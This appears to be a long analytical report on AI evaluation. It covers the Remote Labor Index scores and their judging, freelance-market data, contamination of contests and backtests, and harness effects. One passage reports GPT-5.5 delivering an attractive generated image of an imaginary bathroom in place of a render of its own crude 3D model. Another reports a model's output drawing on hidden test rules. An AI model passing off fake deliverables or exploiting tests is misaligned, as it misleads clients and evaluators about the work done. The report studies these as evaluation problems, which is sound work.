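The judgements are subjective, so it matters whether the judges agree. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement, but this is weak evidence that the judges are consistent, because nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time, since both would reject almost everything. Their agreement on the projects that at least one of them passed would be more informative.

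The human standard also makes 100% an unrealistic target. A second professional who redid these 240 jobs would presumably fall short of the first on some of them, just as the maintainers in METR's study rejected some of the human-written code. Some clients would accept slightly worse work for a tenth of the price, but the index counts it as a failure if the judges think a reasonable client would reject it.

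### The scores from October 2025 to November 2026

Manus, an agent from the company of the same name, did best in the first round, passing six projects. Poor quality, such as childlike drawings, was the most common problem, accounting for 45.6% of failures. Another 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped early. Agents also delivered corrupt files or showed a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

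| Date | Agent | Projects passed | Automation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.17% | 2.3% to 7.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.25% | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.33% | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 11.8% to 21.0% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 99 | 41.3% | 35.2% to 47.6% |

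The last score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The counts in the table follow from the percentages. Scale Labs publishes no confidence intervals for the automation rate, but they are easy to estimate. If an agent passes a share $p$ of $n$ projects, the margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For Fable 5, $p$ is 0.158 and $n$ is 240, which gives a margin of 4.6 percentage points either way. This formula is inaccurate for scores near zero, so the table uses a refinement called the Wilson interval, which gives slightly different figures.

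The intervals are so wide that small differences are meaningless. For example, Manus led Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first round by 2.5% to 0.83%, which is six projects to two. The improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 is large even on a cautious reading, because the bottom of Fable 5.2's interval is well above the top of Fable 5's. The intervals account for luck in which projects the researchers collected, but not for judges' mistakes or for the chance that the same agent would do better or worse on a second attempt.

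Fable 5's score was first reported as 16.1%, which works out to 35 passes on 218 of the 240 projects. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, recounts that the US government made Anthropic withdraw the model three days after its release in June 2026. According to ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, export controls interrupted the test before the judges had results for the other 22 projects. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that the score would still be 14.6% if the model had failed all 22, which were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. The final count of 38 passes implies that it passed three of them.

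Differences between rounds are harder to interpret because the agents' software and budgets changed. In the first round, which Brand and Burnham suspected of understating the models' abilities, an agent could spend at most $30 on a project. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety switched to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, coding agents that developers use every day. It also let the agents operate a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and work for up to 24 hours on each project.

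The new set-up also included a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opened the files, compared them with the brief and demanded changes, as a difficult client would. The first agent kept revising until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center found that adding the critic improved the results and made extra spending more useful.

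The Center reported no score for an older model with the new software, so much of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% could come from the set-up. Comparing models within the July round is safer. Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with the same software, although its limit was $150 per project and the other models' was $50. It also cost more per unit of text, so the larger budget did not buy three times as much work. If the set-up changed again before November, some of the latest rise may also come from that. But a software change would have to be remarkable to explain 61 extra projects, so most of the rise probably reflects a better model.

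### What an automation rate means for a client's costs

The automation rate counts a $20 job and a $10,000 job equally. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also measure *autoflation*, the percentage by which the total cost of the jobs falls if each one goes to the cheapest worker who can do it, human or AI. Suppose professionals charge $100, $200 and $700 for three jobs, and an agent can do only the first, for $20. The automation rate is 33%, but autoflation is 8%, because the total cost falls from $1,000 to $920.

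Even that is optimistic, because the formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. A client who doesn't know which of the three jobs the agent can do has to try it on all of them. That costs $60, plus $900 for the two jobs that still need a professional, so the client saves 4%.

The same effect could be large on the real projects. Professionals charged $143,991 for all 240 of them, an average of $600 per project. If an agent used its whole $150 limit on every project, the attempts would cost $36,000. Fable 5's 38 passes would save the client about $23,000 in professional fees, so the client would lose money overall. At the same spending, Fable 5.2's 99 passes would save about $59,000 and leave the client roughly $23,000 ahead.

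These figures treat the projects the agent passed as average in price. They also overstate the agent's costs, since the Center set the limits so that most projects would finish below them, and Fable 5.2 is cheaper to use than its immediate predecessor. But they leave out the time the client needs to examine 240 deliverables and find the 99 good ones, and the ring shows that a flaw can be easy to miss. Even the newest models may not be good enough for clients who need reliable work on every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

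### Why an AI judge overrated the newest models

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it with an AI judge. The judge opens both versions of a project in the appropriate software, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. The center adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human judges' 3.3%, then used it on two newer models.

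| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the human judges did, and more than twice as many of Opus 4.8's. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. An AI judge could therefore help a developer see which of two versions is better, but anyone who relied on its pass rates to measure performance would have concluded in July that both models did better than Fable 5 actually did.

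GPT-5.5's work on a bathroom design shows how this can happen. The agent had to turn a scanned plan, photographs and measurements into a new floor plan and realistic images of the redesigned room. Such images normally come from a detailed 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a different, imaginary bathroom. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the model to notice the problem. Operating professional software is among AI agents' weakest skills, and the AI judge shares this weakness with the agents it assesses.

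Using older models' work to adjust the AI judge's threshold couldn't solve the problem, because those models often failed in obvious ways, such as leaving out files. A judge that catches such failures can still miss a polished fake. Human judges have a fixed amount of time for each project, so they may also start to miss some fakes as the models improve. The published scores would then be slightly too high, though presumably by much less than the AI judge's scores.

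### Longer jobs were not harder for AI

METR often sums up a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This measure works well for software, where tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI too. If freelance work followed the same pattern, clients could use the Remote Labor Index to decide to give agents the two-hour jobs and leave the 40-hour ones to professionals.

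In the July results, the Center for AI Safety found that the agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that had taken the professionals longer. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. They still struggled to transcribe music or to test a video game by playing it, which a skilled person can do quickly.

Mixing many professions may hide a relationship between project length and difficulty that exists within each one. If long projects happen to be in fields where AI is strong, and short ones in fields where it is weak, length will appear not to matter even if longer 3D modeling jobs are harder than shorter ones. The 38 passes across 23 fields were too few to check this properly. Still, for a client with a mixed list of jobs, the quoted hours are a poor guide to whether an agent can do the work.

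### Have firms replaced freelancers with AI?

Marketplace data provide a different kind of evidence by showing how clients spend their money. Ramp (2026), which helps firms manage their spending, argues that freelance work is the first place to look for the effects of AI. Clients usually hire freelancers for a specific task and can stop using them at any time without making redundancy payments.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) analysed the spending of thousands of Ramp's customers. Among firms already using freelance marketplaces in early 2022, the share of spending that went to them fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. The share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from nothing to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

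Some of that fall would have happened without AI. Many firms hire a freelancer for one project and don't need another, so some firms in a sample that was hiring in 2022 will stop over time. The method leaves out the firms that started hiring later and would have taken their place. Firms may also have found freelancers they liked and begun paying them directly, which would not count as marketplace spending.

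To better test whether AI was replacing freelancers, Stevens compared firms that had depended heavily on marketplaces before ChatGPT with firms that had barely used them. If it was, the heavily dependent firms should have cut their marketplace spending more and increased their AI spending more. By the third quarter of 2025, their marketplace share had fallen by 15 percentage points more than that of the least dependent firms, and their AI share had risen by 0.8 points more.

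From this comparison, Stevens estimates that the most dependent firms spent an extra $0.03 on AI for every $1 they cut from marketplaces. (Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, which fits his stated 20- to 25-fold saving better.) For firms in the next group down, the figure was $0.30. This large difference suggests that the method doesn't measure the price of replacing a freelancer very precisely. Stevens also notes that he can't see what firms spend on the staff and computing they need to use AI. The heavily dependent firms' marketplace spending was also unusually high in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so part of the later fall may have been a return to normal.

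The study is good evidence that many firms moved money away from freelance marketplaces as they started paying for AI, but weaker evidence that AI did the freelancers' old jobs. The share of the firms' spending that went to AI grew to more than four times the largest share they had ever spent on marketplaces, so most of the AI spending must have been for something else.

### Why falling demand is weak evidence of capability

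Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Huxiu also cites the data firm Vollna, which examined more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found fewer posts in 11 of 12 main categories. Writing posts fell 32% and translation posts fell 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level posts fell 29.3%.

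But the whole market fell by 19.1% in the same half-year, so entry-level posts fell by only about 13% relative to the market. AI may have caused some of the general fall, but a weaker economy, higher fees or competition from other sites could also have contributed, and the total doesn't show how much of the fall was due to each.

Researchers try to rule out such general causes by comparing jobs that AI is likely to affect with jobs that it isn't. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes an analysis of 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT's release, posts for work that is easy to automate fell by an average of 21% relative to posts for more manual work. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a later study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA, which followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork until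 March 2026. It found a smaller drop in demand, about 7%, in the fields most exposed to AI. Clients in those fields also came to rely less on ratings and credentials.

These comparisons make it likely that AI caused some of the decline. They don't show that AI could do the work as well as the freelancers, and the timing suggests that it often couldn't. The 21% fall had happened by mid-2023, more than two years before the first Remote Labor Index results, in which the best agent, working alone, passed only 2.5% of projects. The jobs were not the same, though, since the index deliberately includes much more than writing and coding.

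Clients can replace a freelancer with AI even if the AI can't match the freelancer's work. A shop owner who used to pay $100 for product descriptions may now write them herself with a chatbot's help, supplying the judgement and correcting its mistakes. She might also accept a worse result because it costs almost nothing. In both cases, Upwork would lose a job post even though an agent working alone would fail the Remote Labor Index's test.

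INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* summarises research in which the best-performing freelancers had the steepest falls in both jobs and pay after ChatGPT's release. This also fits poorly with the idea that demand tracks AI's capability. If clients had switched only where AI was equally good, weaker freelancers should have lost more, since their work was easier to match. One explanation is that the best freelancers charge the most, so clients save more by replacing them even if the AI's work is worse.

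Some clients who switched to AI have since regretted it. InternetUA's *Компанії наймають фрилансерів виправляти помилки ШІ* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that jobs to repair AI-made work rose by 87% in a year on Freelancer.com and by 70% on Upwork. Freelancer.com had 10,760 such posts between August 2025 and June 2026, most often for graphics. The company found them by searching for phrases such as "fix AI", so the count may include some requests to repair AI software.

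A client offered the illustrator Todd Van Linda about $500 to correct 13 to 15 AI-made pictures for a children's book, expecting each to take 15 minutes. At his rate of $65 an hour, that would have paid for about half an hour per picture. He turned the job down because doing it well could take much longer. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) reports that other freelancers also complain that clients offer too little for this work. The marketplace lost an illustration job when the client first used AI for the pictures, even though the AI had not done that job properly.

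Demand can also rise as AI gets better. If freelancers use AI to work faster and charge less, clients may order more, and some clients will want help with AI itself. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* describes AI's replacement of freelancers as real but limited and temporary. OpenAI and Upwork would both benefit if clients and freelancers believed that, but Upwork's figures are not all favorable. Huxiu reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in early 2026, while the average payment per contract fell by 13%.

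Upwork could answer the question much more directly by letting a few clearly labelled agents bid for suitable jobs. It already knows which contracts end in accepted work, a dispute or a refund, so it could compare the share of the agents' work that clients accepted and paid for with the share for freelancers on similar jobs. That comparison would be much better evidence of AI's ability than the number of jobs that clients no longer post.

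## Can an AI already have seen the tasks in a live contest?

An AI entrant cannot have trained on the exact tasks of a live contest if its training ended before anyone other than the organisers had seen them. It has usually trained on many similar tasks, and how much that matters depends on the conclusion being drawn from the result. Replays of old contests and forecasts of past events offer much less protection against prior exposure, and researchers have repeatedly found that models did better on them because they had memorised some of the answers.

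### How timing protects a contest

A model learns nothing new after training unless its developer trains it again or it reads new text while working. Nvidia ran its system on the 2026 olympiad problems before the organisers published them, so the model's training data could not have included them.

Replays lack this guarantee and rely on the *training cutoff*, the date on which a model's training data supposedly ends. That date often covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and developers may use newer material in later stages, so a model's release date is a safer limit. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the pre-training data for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra runs to September 2025 and its later-stage data to May 2026. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) gives the same warning about its own result. The physics olympiad took place six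 months after Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated cutoff but seven months before the model's release, so the problems could still have been in its training data.

Nvidia's score on IOI 2026 is therefore more trustworthy than its score on IOI 2025. Ginsburg's team kept the 2025 problems out of its own training data. But its larger model was built on Nemotron 3 Ultra and trained on solutions written by another 2026 model, and either of those models could already have been trained on the 2025 problems. Some of the 502.0 points on IOI 2025 may therefore come from recall. If the IOI 2026 run took place when Nvidia says it did, recall can't explain any of its 535.4 points.

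Forecasting tournaments on open questions have the strongest protection against leaks of the four platforms, because nobody knows the answers yet. Programming contests come second, since their setters know the answers but keep the problems secret until the contest starts. On Codeforces, expert testers also check that a problem has never appeared elsewhere, according to *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

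Bug bounties rank third for protection against an AI having seen the task. The organisation didn't know about the flaw, but its website and descriptions of nearly identical flaws on other sites may have been public for years. The freelance evidence is the least protected. A new job on Upwork would be about as safe as a contest problem, but the Remote Labor Index uses finished jobs, so a complete answer to each one existed before the test.

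### Scores that fall after the cutoff

Contest problems have exact dates, so researchers can look for contamination. A model that had memorised older problems should do worse on those published after its training data ended. For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 on AtCoder, Codeforces and LeetCode, a site popular for practising job-interview questions. They tested 52 models, with ten attempts per problem, and measured the share of programs that passed every test.

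One DeepSeek model scored about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 but about 0% on those from September, the month of its release. GPT-4o's scores dropped on problems published from November 2023, around its stated training cutoff. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic change over the same months, so the drops were not simply due to LeetCode problems becoming harder. Scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly stable, so the memorised material probably came mostly from LeetCode.

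*AlgoBench* (2026) provides another check on whether newer problems are just harder. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of problems from 2020 but only 63.8% of those from 2024. On altered versions of the same problems, its score fell by 38.2 points for 2020 and 23.1 points for 2024, to about 44% and 41%. Because it did almost equally well on the altered problems from both years, memorisation seems to explain most of the 18.6-point gap on the originals. Copies of older problems and their solutions have had more time to spread online.

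The programming language made a difference too. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate in Java fell from 52.0% on tasks from before its training cutoff to 32.8% on later ones. In OCaml and Haskell, which appear much less often in training data, its success rate was low on both sets of tasks. This is consistent with GPT-4o having memorised Java solutions, although low scores also have less room to fall.

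Dates alone don't stop a model with web access from looking up a solution during the test. For LiveCodeBench Pro, Zheng and colleagues collected 584 problems during contests, before solutions appeared online, and tested the models without tools. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 53% of medium problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones. Its Codeforces-style rating was 2,116, whereas OpenAI had reported 2,719 for o4-mini with tools and several attempts. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the tools and extra attempts, so we can't infer much about contamination from it. These results are also long out of date as a measure of what AI can do, given what happened at the 2026 AtCoder finals.

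They also found a fall in scores that may have had nothing to do with memory. Across successive contests, o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2,300 to around 1,900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by nearly 600 points, possibly because setters had begun to write problems that exploited AI's weaknesses to stop contestants from cheating with it. Someone making a simple before-and-after comparison could mistake this fall for contamination.

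### Repeating the test on newer models

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this comparison can be badly misleading. Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models forecasting questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the models had no outcomes to remember. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, because their knowledge was more current for events soon after the cutoff.

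They instead compare a model with others that have different cutoffs and look for a sudden change in its relative score at its own cutoff. They applied this to 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, using models with 2025 cutoffs for comparison. GPT-4o's relative score fell by 9.0 percentage points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither score changed significantly at the other dates tested. This is much better evidence of contamination than a falling score alone, because a batch of harder problems would have affected all the models at the same time.

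There is less evidence about newer models. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 322 contest problems for *InteractBench*, in which a program has to uncover hidden information by asking questions. They found no sudden drop in performance by date for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. However, they grouped the problems by year, and a drop partway through the latest year would barely show in yearly averages.

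The newest models are even harder to test this way. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists cutoffs as late as June 2026, which leaves only a few months of fresh problems. It found no stated cutoff for models from several Chinese developers. If a model solves 80% of 100 new problems, the margin of error is about 8 points, so even a fall as large as GPT-4o's would be hard to distinguish from chance. A model that solves nearly every problem may show no fall at all.

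When a developer publishes the model itself, researchers can look for memorised tasks directly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base one problem from HumanEval, an old coding benchmark, and let it keep writing after its answer. The model then reproduced the next four problems and their official solutions, including a spelling mistake. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of the benchmark. This method can prove contamination but can't rule it out, since a model may have learned from a problem without being able to recite it.

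### What can still leak on each platform

In a programming contest, the most serious remaining risk is web access, because the system could find a solution that another contestant posted early, especially in an online contest that lasts two weeks. The IOI forbids internet access, and OpenAI's system had none at the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final. For any other entry, the logs should show what the system looked up.

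Developers also use problems from earlier rounds to adjust their harnesses and training. Ginsburg's team used the IOI 2025 problems to decide which model's solutions to train on and how to choose programs in the last round of submissions. That makes the system's IOI 2025 score a poor guide to how it would do on new problems, though people prepare with past problems too. The standard version of the method did slightly better on the 2026 problems than on the 2025 set, so there is no sign that it works only on one year's problems, although better training in between could have hidden a small drop on new problems.

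In a bug bounty programme, the check for duplicates shows only that a flaw was new to the organisation. Suppose several organisations run an old version of a program with a weakness published years ago. An AI that knows the weakness from its training only has to find which sites use that version. Each organisation might accept its report as new, even though the AI didn't discover the weakness. XBOW's counts don't separate such reports from original discoveries.

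The GlobalProtect flaw is better evidence of discovery, because the manufacturer, Palo Alto Networks, hadn't known about it. But once Palo Alto Networks had published its advisory, any later system could have reported the same flaw on other companies' sites. Whether an AI discovers a flaw or reuses a published one hardly matters to someone worried about attacks, since a criminal can do just as much damage with either.

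Freelancers often display finished work in online portfolios, so an AI may have trained on the files that judges compare with its work. That could apply to the 33 projects that Mazeika and colleagues found online and to some of the work they bought from freelancers. Even if Claude Fable 5.2 had passed all 33 only because it had seen them, it would still have passed about 66 of the other 207, or 32%. The effect of memorization is probably much smaller than that, because a detailed 3D model or a video is far harder to reproduce from memory than a short program. An agent that can search the web and download the original would be a bigger problem.

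### Forecasts of events that have already happened

The answers to a forecasting tournament can take months to arrive, so researchers often use a *backtest*, in which a model forecasts past events as though they hadn't happened yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a backtest can reveal the answers to the model.

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A researcher running a backtest in 2025 can include only questions that already have an answer. The answer could not have been "yes" before 2026, so the question's inclusion in the test shows that the answer is "no".

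If a good forecaster in 2021 would have given the Queen a 40% chance, that forecaster would have put 60% on the correct answer. An AI that noticed the trick could put 99% on it without knowing anything about her health, and gain $100 \ln(0.99/0.60)$, or about 50 points, on Metaculus's head-to-head scale. Paleka and colleagues found that the answer could be inferred this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. At 50 points each, these questions would add about 2 and 5 points to an AI's average. The Pro team beat the bot team by only 1.25 points in spring 2026.

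Search engines also leak later information, even when restricted to old pages. Website owners update articles without changing the date, and today's search engines rank old pages by what later turned out to matter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, a year before the pandemic, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify when they learned something.

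The model may also remember the outcome, and even a vague memory is enough to distort the score. Zhang and Stadie measure error as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome set to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If memory moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome, it removes a share $w(2-w)$ of that error. For example, if a model without the memory would have given 40% to something that happened, its error would have been $0.6^2 = 0.36$. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, cuts the error by three-quarters, to 0.09.

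To test this, they trained two copies of an open model on text that included invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both, except that only the first copy's articles stated the outcomes. With one article per question, the first copy's average error was about 0.01 lower than the second's, and with 64 articles per question it was 0.063 lower.

They then looked for the same effect in commercial models by comparing GPT-5.5's answers to past questions with forecasts that two earlier GPT-5 models had made before the events. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger for questions that resolved just before its December 2025 cutoff than for those that resolved just after. This difference is larger than the effect of the 64 planted articles, though the two measurements aren't strictly comparable. When they used other developers' models for comparison, they found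 no significant jump for GPT-5.5 or three other models, but this test could have missed effects of this size.

Tournaments on open questions avoid all of these leaks. The organisers don't know the answers when they choose the questions, and neither a search engine nor a model's memory can contain an outcome that hasn't happened. An AI may still be able to copy other people's forecasts, as on ForecastBench's market questions. In the Metaculus comparison, the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.

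### Is it unfair to have practised on similar problems?

Human finalists have spent years practicing on old contest problems, and nobody discounts their medals for it. It can seem inconsistent to discount an AI's results for the same preparation.

The comparison with people is fair when the problem is new and the aim is to predict how well the entrant will do in the next contest or in similar work. A contestant who recognises a method from an old problem still has to adapt it and write a program that is correct and fast enough. Engineers also reuse known methods most of the time. Under these conditions, the 22,000 past problems that Nvidia collected are no more a defect than a medallist's training is.

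A live contest fails as a test of skill when the entrant remembers an answer rather than a method. One way to check for this is to change a familiar task slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did this with 89 software tasks, changing the requirements or the starting code. Scores fell from 83.8% to 68.0% for the model Kimi K3.1 Pro and from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, which would also lower scores, and no people attempted both versions for comparison.

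A second, more direct check in the same study used tasks from another benchmark. In 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that it had not been given and that seemed to come from the hidden tests. This happened in only one task with its predecessor. Such knowledge goes well beyond ordinary practice, and a live contest prevents it because the hidden tests are as new as the problems.

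Practice also matters when someone treats a contest result as a sign of general intelligence. A teenager who reaches gold after a few thousand problems must learn quickly, and would probably learn other difficult things quickly too. Nvidia trained the general version of its larger model on 477,642 worked solutions. A gold medal after that much practice is weaker evidence that the model could handle unfamiliar tasks.

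The models of 2025 had the uneven skills that heavy practice might produce. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high performed above the level of a grandmaster, one of the highest titles on Codeforces, in only three categories of problem. All three reward known techniques or systematic derivation. The model's rating was around 1,500 on interactive problems, where a program has to send queries to get its information. People's ratings varied less between categories.

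The 2026 AtCoder finals are harder to explain this way. The people OpenAI's system beat there had also practised on past contests, and the organisers had picked the heuristic problem to suit the human contestants.

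## How much of a result is owed to people and computing power rather than the model?

The harness and the computing budget can determine whether a model reaches a gold medal. In one controlled test on the IOI 2025 problems, a model scored about 300 points when the harness submitted the model's programs at random. It scored 447, enough for gold, when a better harness selected from the same programs. People built that harness, but the model then worked without them, as most AI entrants in programming contests and forecasting tournaments do. In bug bounty programmes, people have done more, such as choosing the targets and checking the reports.

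### When people help

The timing of human help affects what a result shows. A harness built before the event can work on many other tasks, so it can reasonably be counted as part of the AI system. That reasoning doesn't extend to help during the event, which requires a skilled person every time. A human check just before submission can't report a flaw or an answer that the system missed, but it removes mistakes that would have counted against the system.

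The table sorts the main AI entrants by when people helped, starting with those that had the least help. The last two rows are mixed teams, described later in this section. In one, Upwork's experts commented on AI agents' work. In the other, Team Unagi, a group of programmers, used AI to improve its own code.

| AI entrant | When people helped | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus' in-house bots | Before | Wrote one short prompt |
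| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | Before | Combined several general models |
| OpenAI, AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | Before | Built a small harness |
| OpenAI, IOI 2025 | Before | Devised a strategy for choosing submissions |
| Remote Labor Index agents | Before | Supplied professional software and a critic agent |
| ALE-Agent, contest 058 | Before | Built a harness that included expert knowledge of such contests |
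| Nvidia, IOI 2026 | Before | Trained the model on past problems and built a five-round harness |
| GreeneiBot2, Metaculus spring 2026 | Before, and possibly between questions | Built a research pipeline, which the rules let its developer revise |
| XBOW, HackerOne 2025 | Before and after | Helped choose targets and reviewed every finding |
| Thacker and JD's system, 2026 | Before and probably after | Chose targets, wrote instructions and reported the finds |
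| Agents in Upwork's experiment | During | Told the agent which requirements it had failed |
| Team Unagi, ICFP contest 2025 | Throughout | Wrote the original code and chose which part the AI should improve |

Most of these descriptions come from the developers, and outsiders can rarely confirm that nobody intervened. When help was given is also a poor guide to how much was given. Metaculus' short prompt and Nvidia's training on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions both came before the event.

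### What a harness added at the IOI

The controlled test comes from Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. They used gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI has released for anyone to download, and kept to the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. Their harness, GenCluster, works in four steps:

1. The model writes up to 5,000 programs for each subtask.
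2. The harness runs them on 100 test inputs, which the model also helped to create, and groups programs that give identical outputs.
3. One program from each group plays ten matches against programs from other groups. In each match, the model reads both programs and picks the better one.
4. The harness submits programs from the groups with the most wins, starting with the hardest subtask.

| How the harness chose programs | Programs per subtask | Score |
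|---|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 5,000 | 277.4 |
| Largest groups | 5,000 | 299.9 |
| At random | 5,000 | 300.1 |
| Most common outputs | 5,000 | 314.2 |
| GenCluster | 50 | 332.3 |
| GenCluster | 5,000 | 446.8 |

The threshold for gold was 438.3. GenCluster cleared it by only about 8 points, so a repeat with newly written programs might miss it. The gap between GenCluster and the simpler methods is far larger.

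No single share of the 147-point improvement over random choice can be credited to computing power, because extra programs and better selection each make the other more valuable. If the extra programs come first, they gain nothing, since randomly chosen programs are equally good on average whether they come from a small pool or a large one. Better selection then gains all 147 points. If better selection comes first, it gains 32 points with the small pool, and the extra programs gain the other 115. Selection therefore accounts for either 100% or 22% of the improvement, depending on the order.

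The model still limits the result, because a harness can only submit what the model has written. Samadi and colleagues tested four openly available models with 5,000 programs per subtask and no limit on submissions, which is equivalent to always selecting the best program. Only gpt-oss-120b reached the gold threshold.

Better models also seem to need fewer candidate programs per problem. According to Samadi and colleagues, AlphaCode 2, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind, generated up to a million per problem to beat 85% of Codeforces participants. OpenAI's specialised model for IOI 2024 used up to 10,000 per problem, and o3 used 1,000 with a simpler way of choosing among them. The contests and limits differed, so these figures show only a rough trend.

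### In-house and engineered bots on Metaculus

Metaculus' forecasting tournaments are close to a natural experiment, because Metaculus enters its own simple bots alongside those of outside developers. It ran 65 of its own in spring 2026. A typical in-house bot searches for news, puts the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, forecasts five times and combines the answers. The prompt includes instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario each for Yes and No. The prompt has changed little since 2024, so the in-house bots mainly show what different models can do with little help.

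Metaculus's in-house bots were competitive at first. The best one came fourth and sixth in the two seasons of 2024, first in the first quarter of 2025 and second in the next. Metaculus concluded in 2025 that models mattered more than prompts or harnesses. By autumn 2025, however, the best standard in-house bot had fallen to 14th of 134, though a modified one that searched more thoroughly came tenth. In spring 2026, the best in-house bot came 18th of 173, the first time none had reached the top ten.

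The early results probably made harnesses look less useful than they were. Wilson and Bash pointed out that the in-house bot that won in the first quarter of 2025 used OpenAI's o1, which most other developers avoided because of its cost. An expensive model in a simple harness was therefore competing against mostly cheaper models in more elaborate ones. By autumn, 34 of the 39 developers who answered Metaculus' survey were using frontier models, and differences between harnesses began to show.

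Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates how much a good harness helped in that autumn season. The five best outside bots beat a simple bot with a comparable model by 5 to 11 points per question. Simple bots had been improving by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out, so Metaculus estimates that a good harness is equivalent to about nine months of model progress. This estimate is for the best harnesses, and is probably too high even for them, because Metaculus picked the five bots that had finished on top, which were probably luckier than average as well as better built.

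The spring 2026 result is harder to credit to engineering alone, because outside developers could switch to newer models during the season while the in-house bots stayed the same. Nine of the ten best-placed outside developers who answered the survey used GPT-5.4, whereas the best in-house bot used GPT-5.1. But a newer model isn't always a better forecaster. At the same reasoning setting, the in-house bot with GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower than the one with GPT-5.1, although the difference was smaller than the margin of error.

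GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, does far more research than an in-house bot. *FutureEval Spring Results* passes on its developer's description:

1. Several research tools run in parallel, including a news service, two Perplexity search models and GPT-5 with web search.
2. Other tools open the web pages that will settle the question, take screenshots and read them.
3. Language models make forecasts, with special handling for numeric questions.
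4. The software checks that each forecast fits Metaculus' format and combines the results of several runs.

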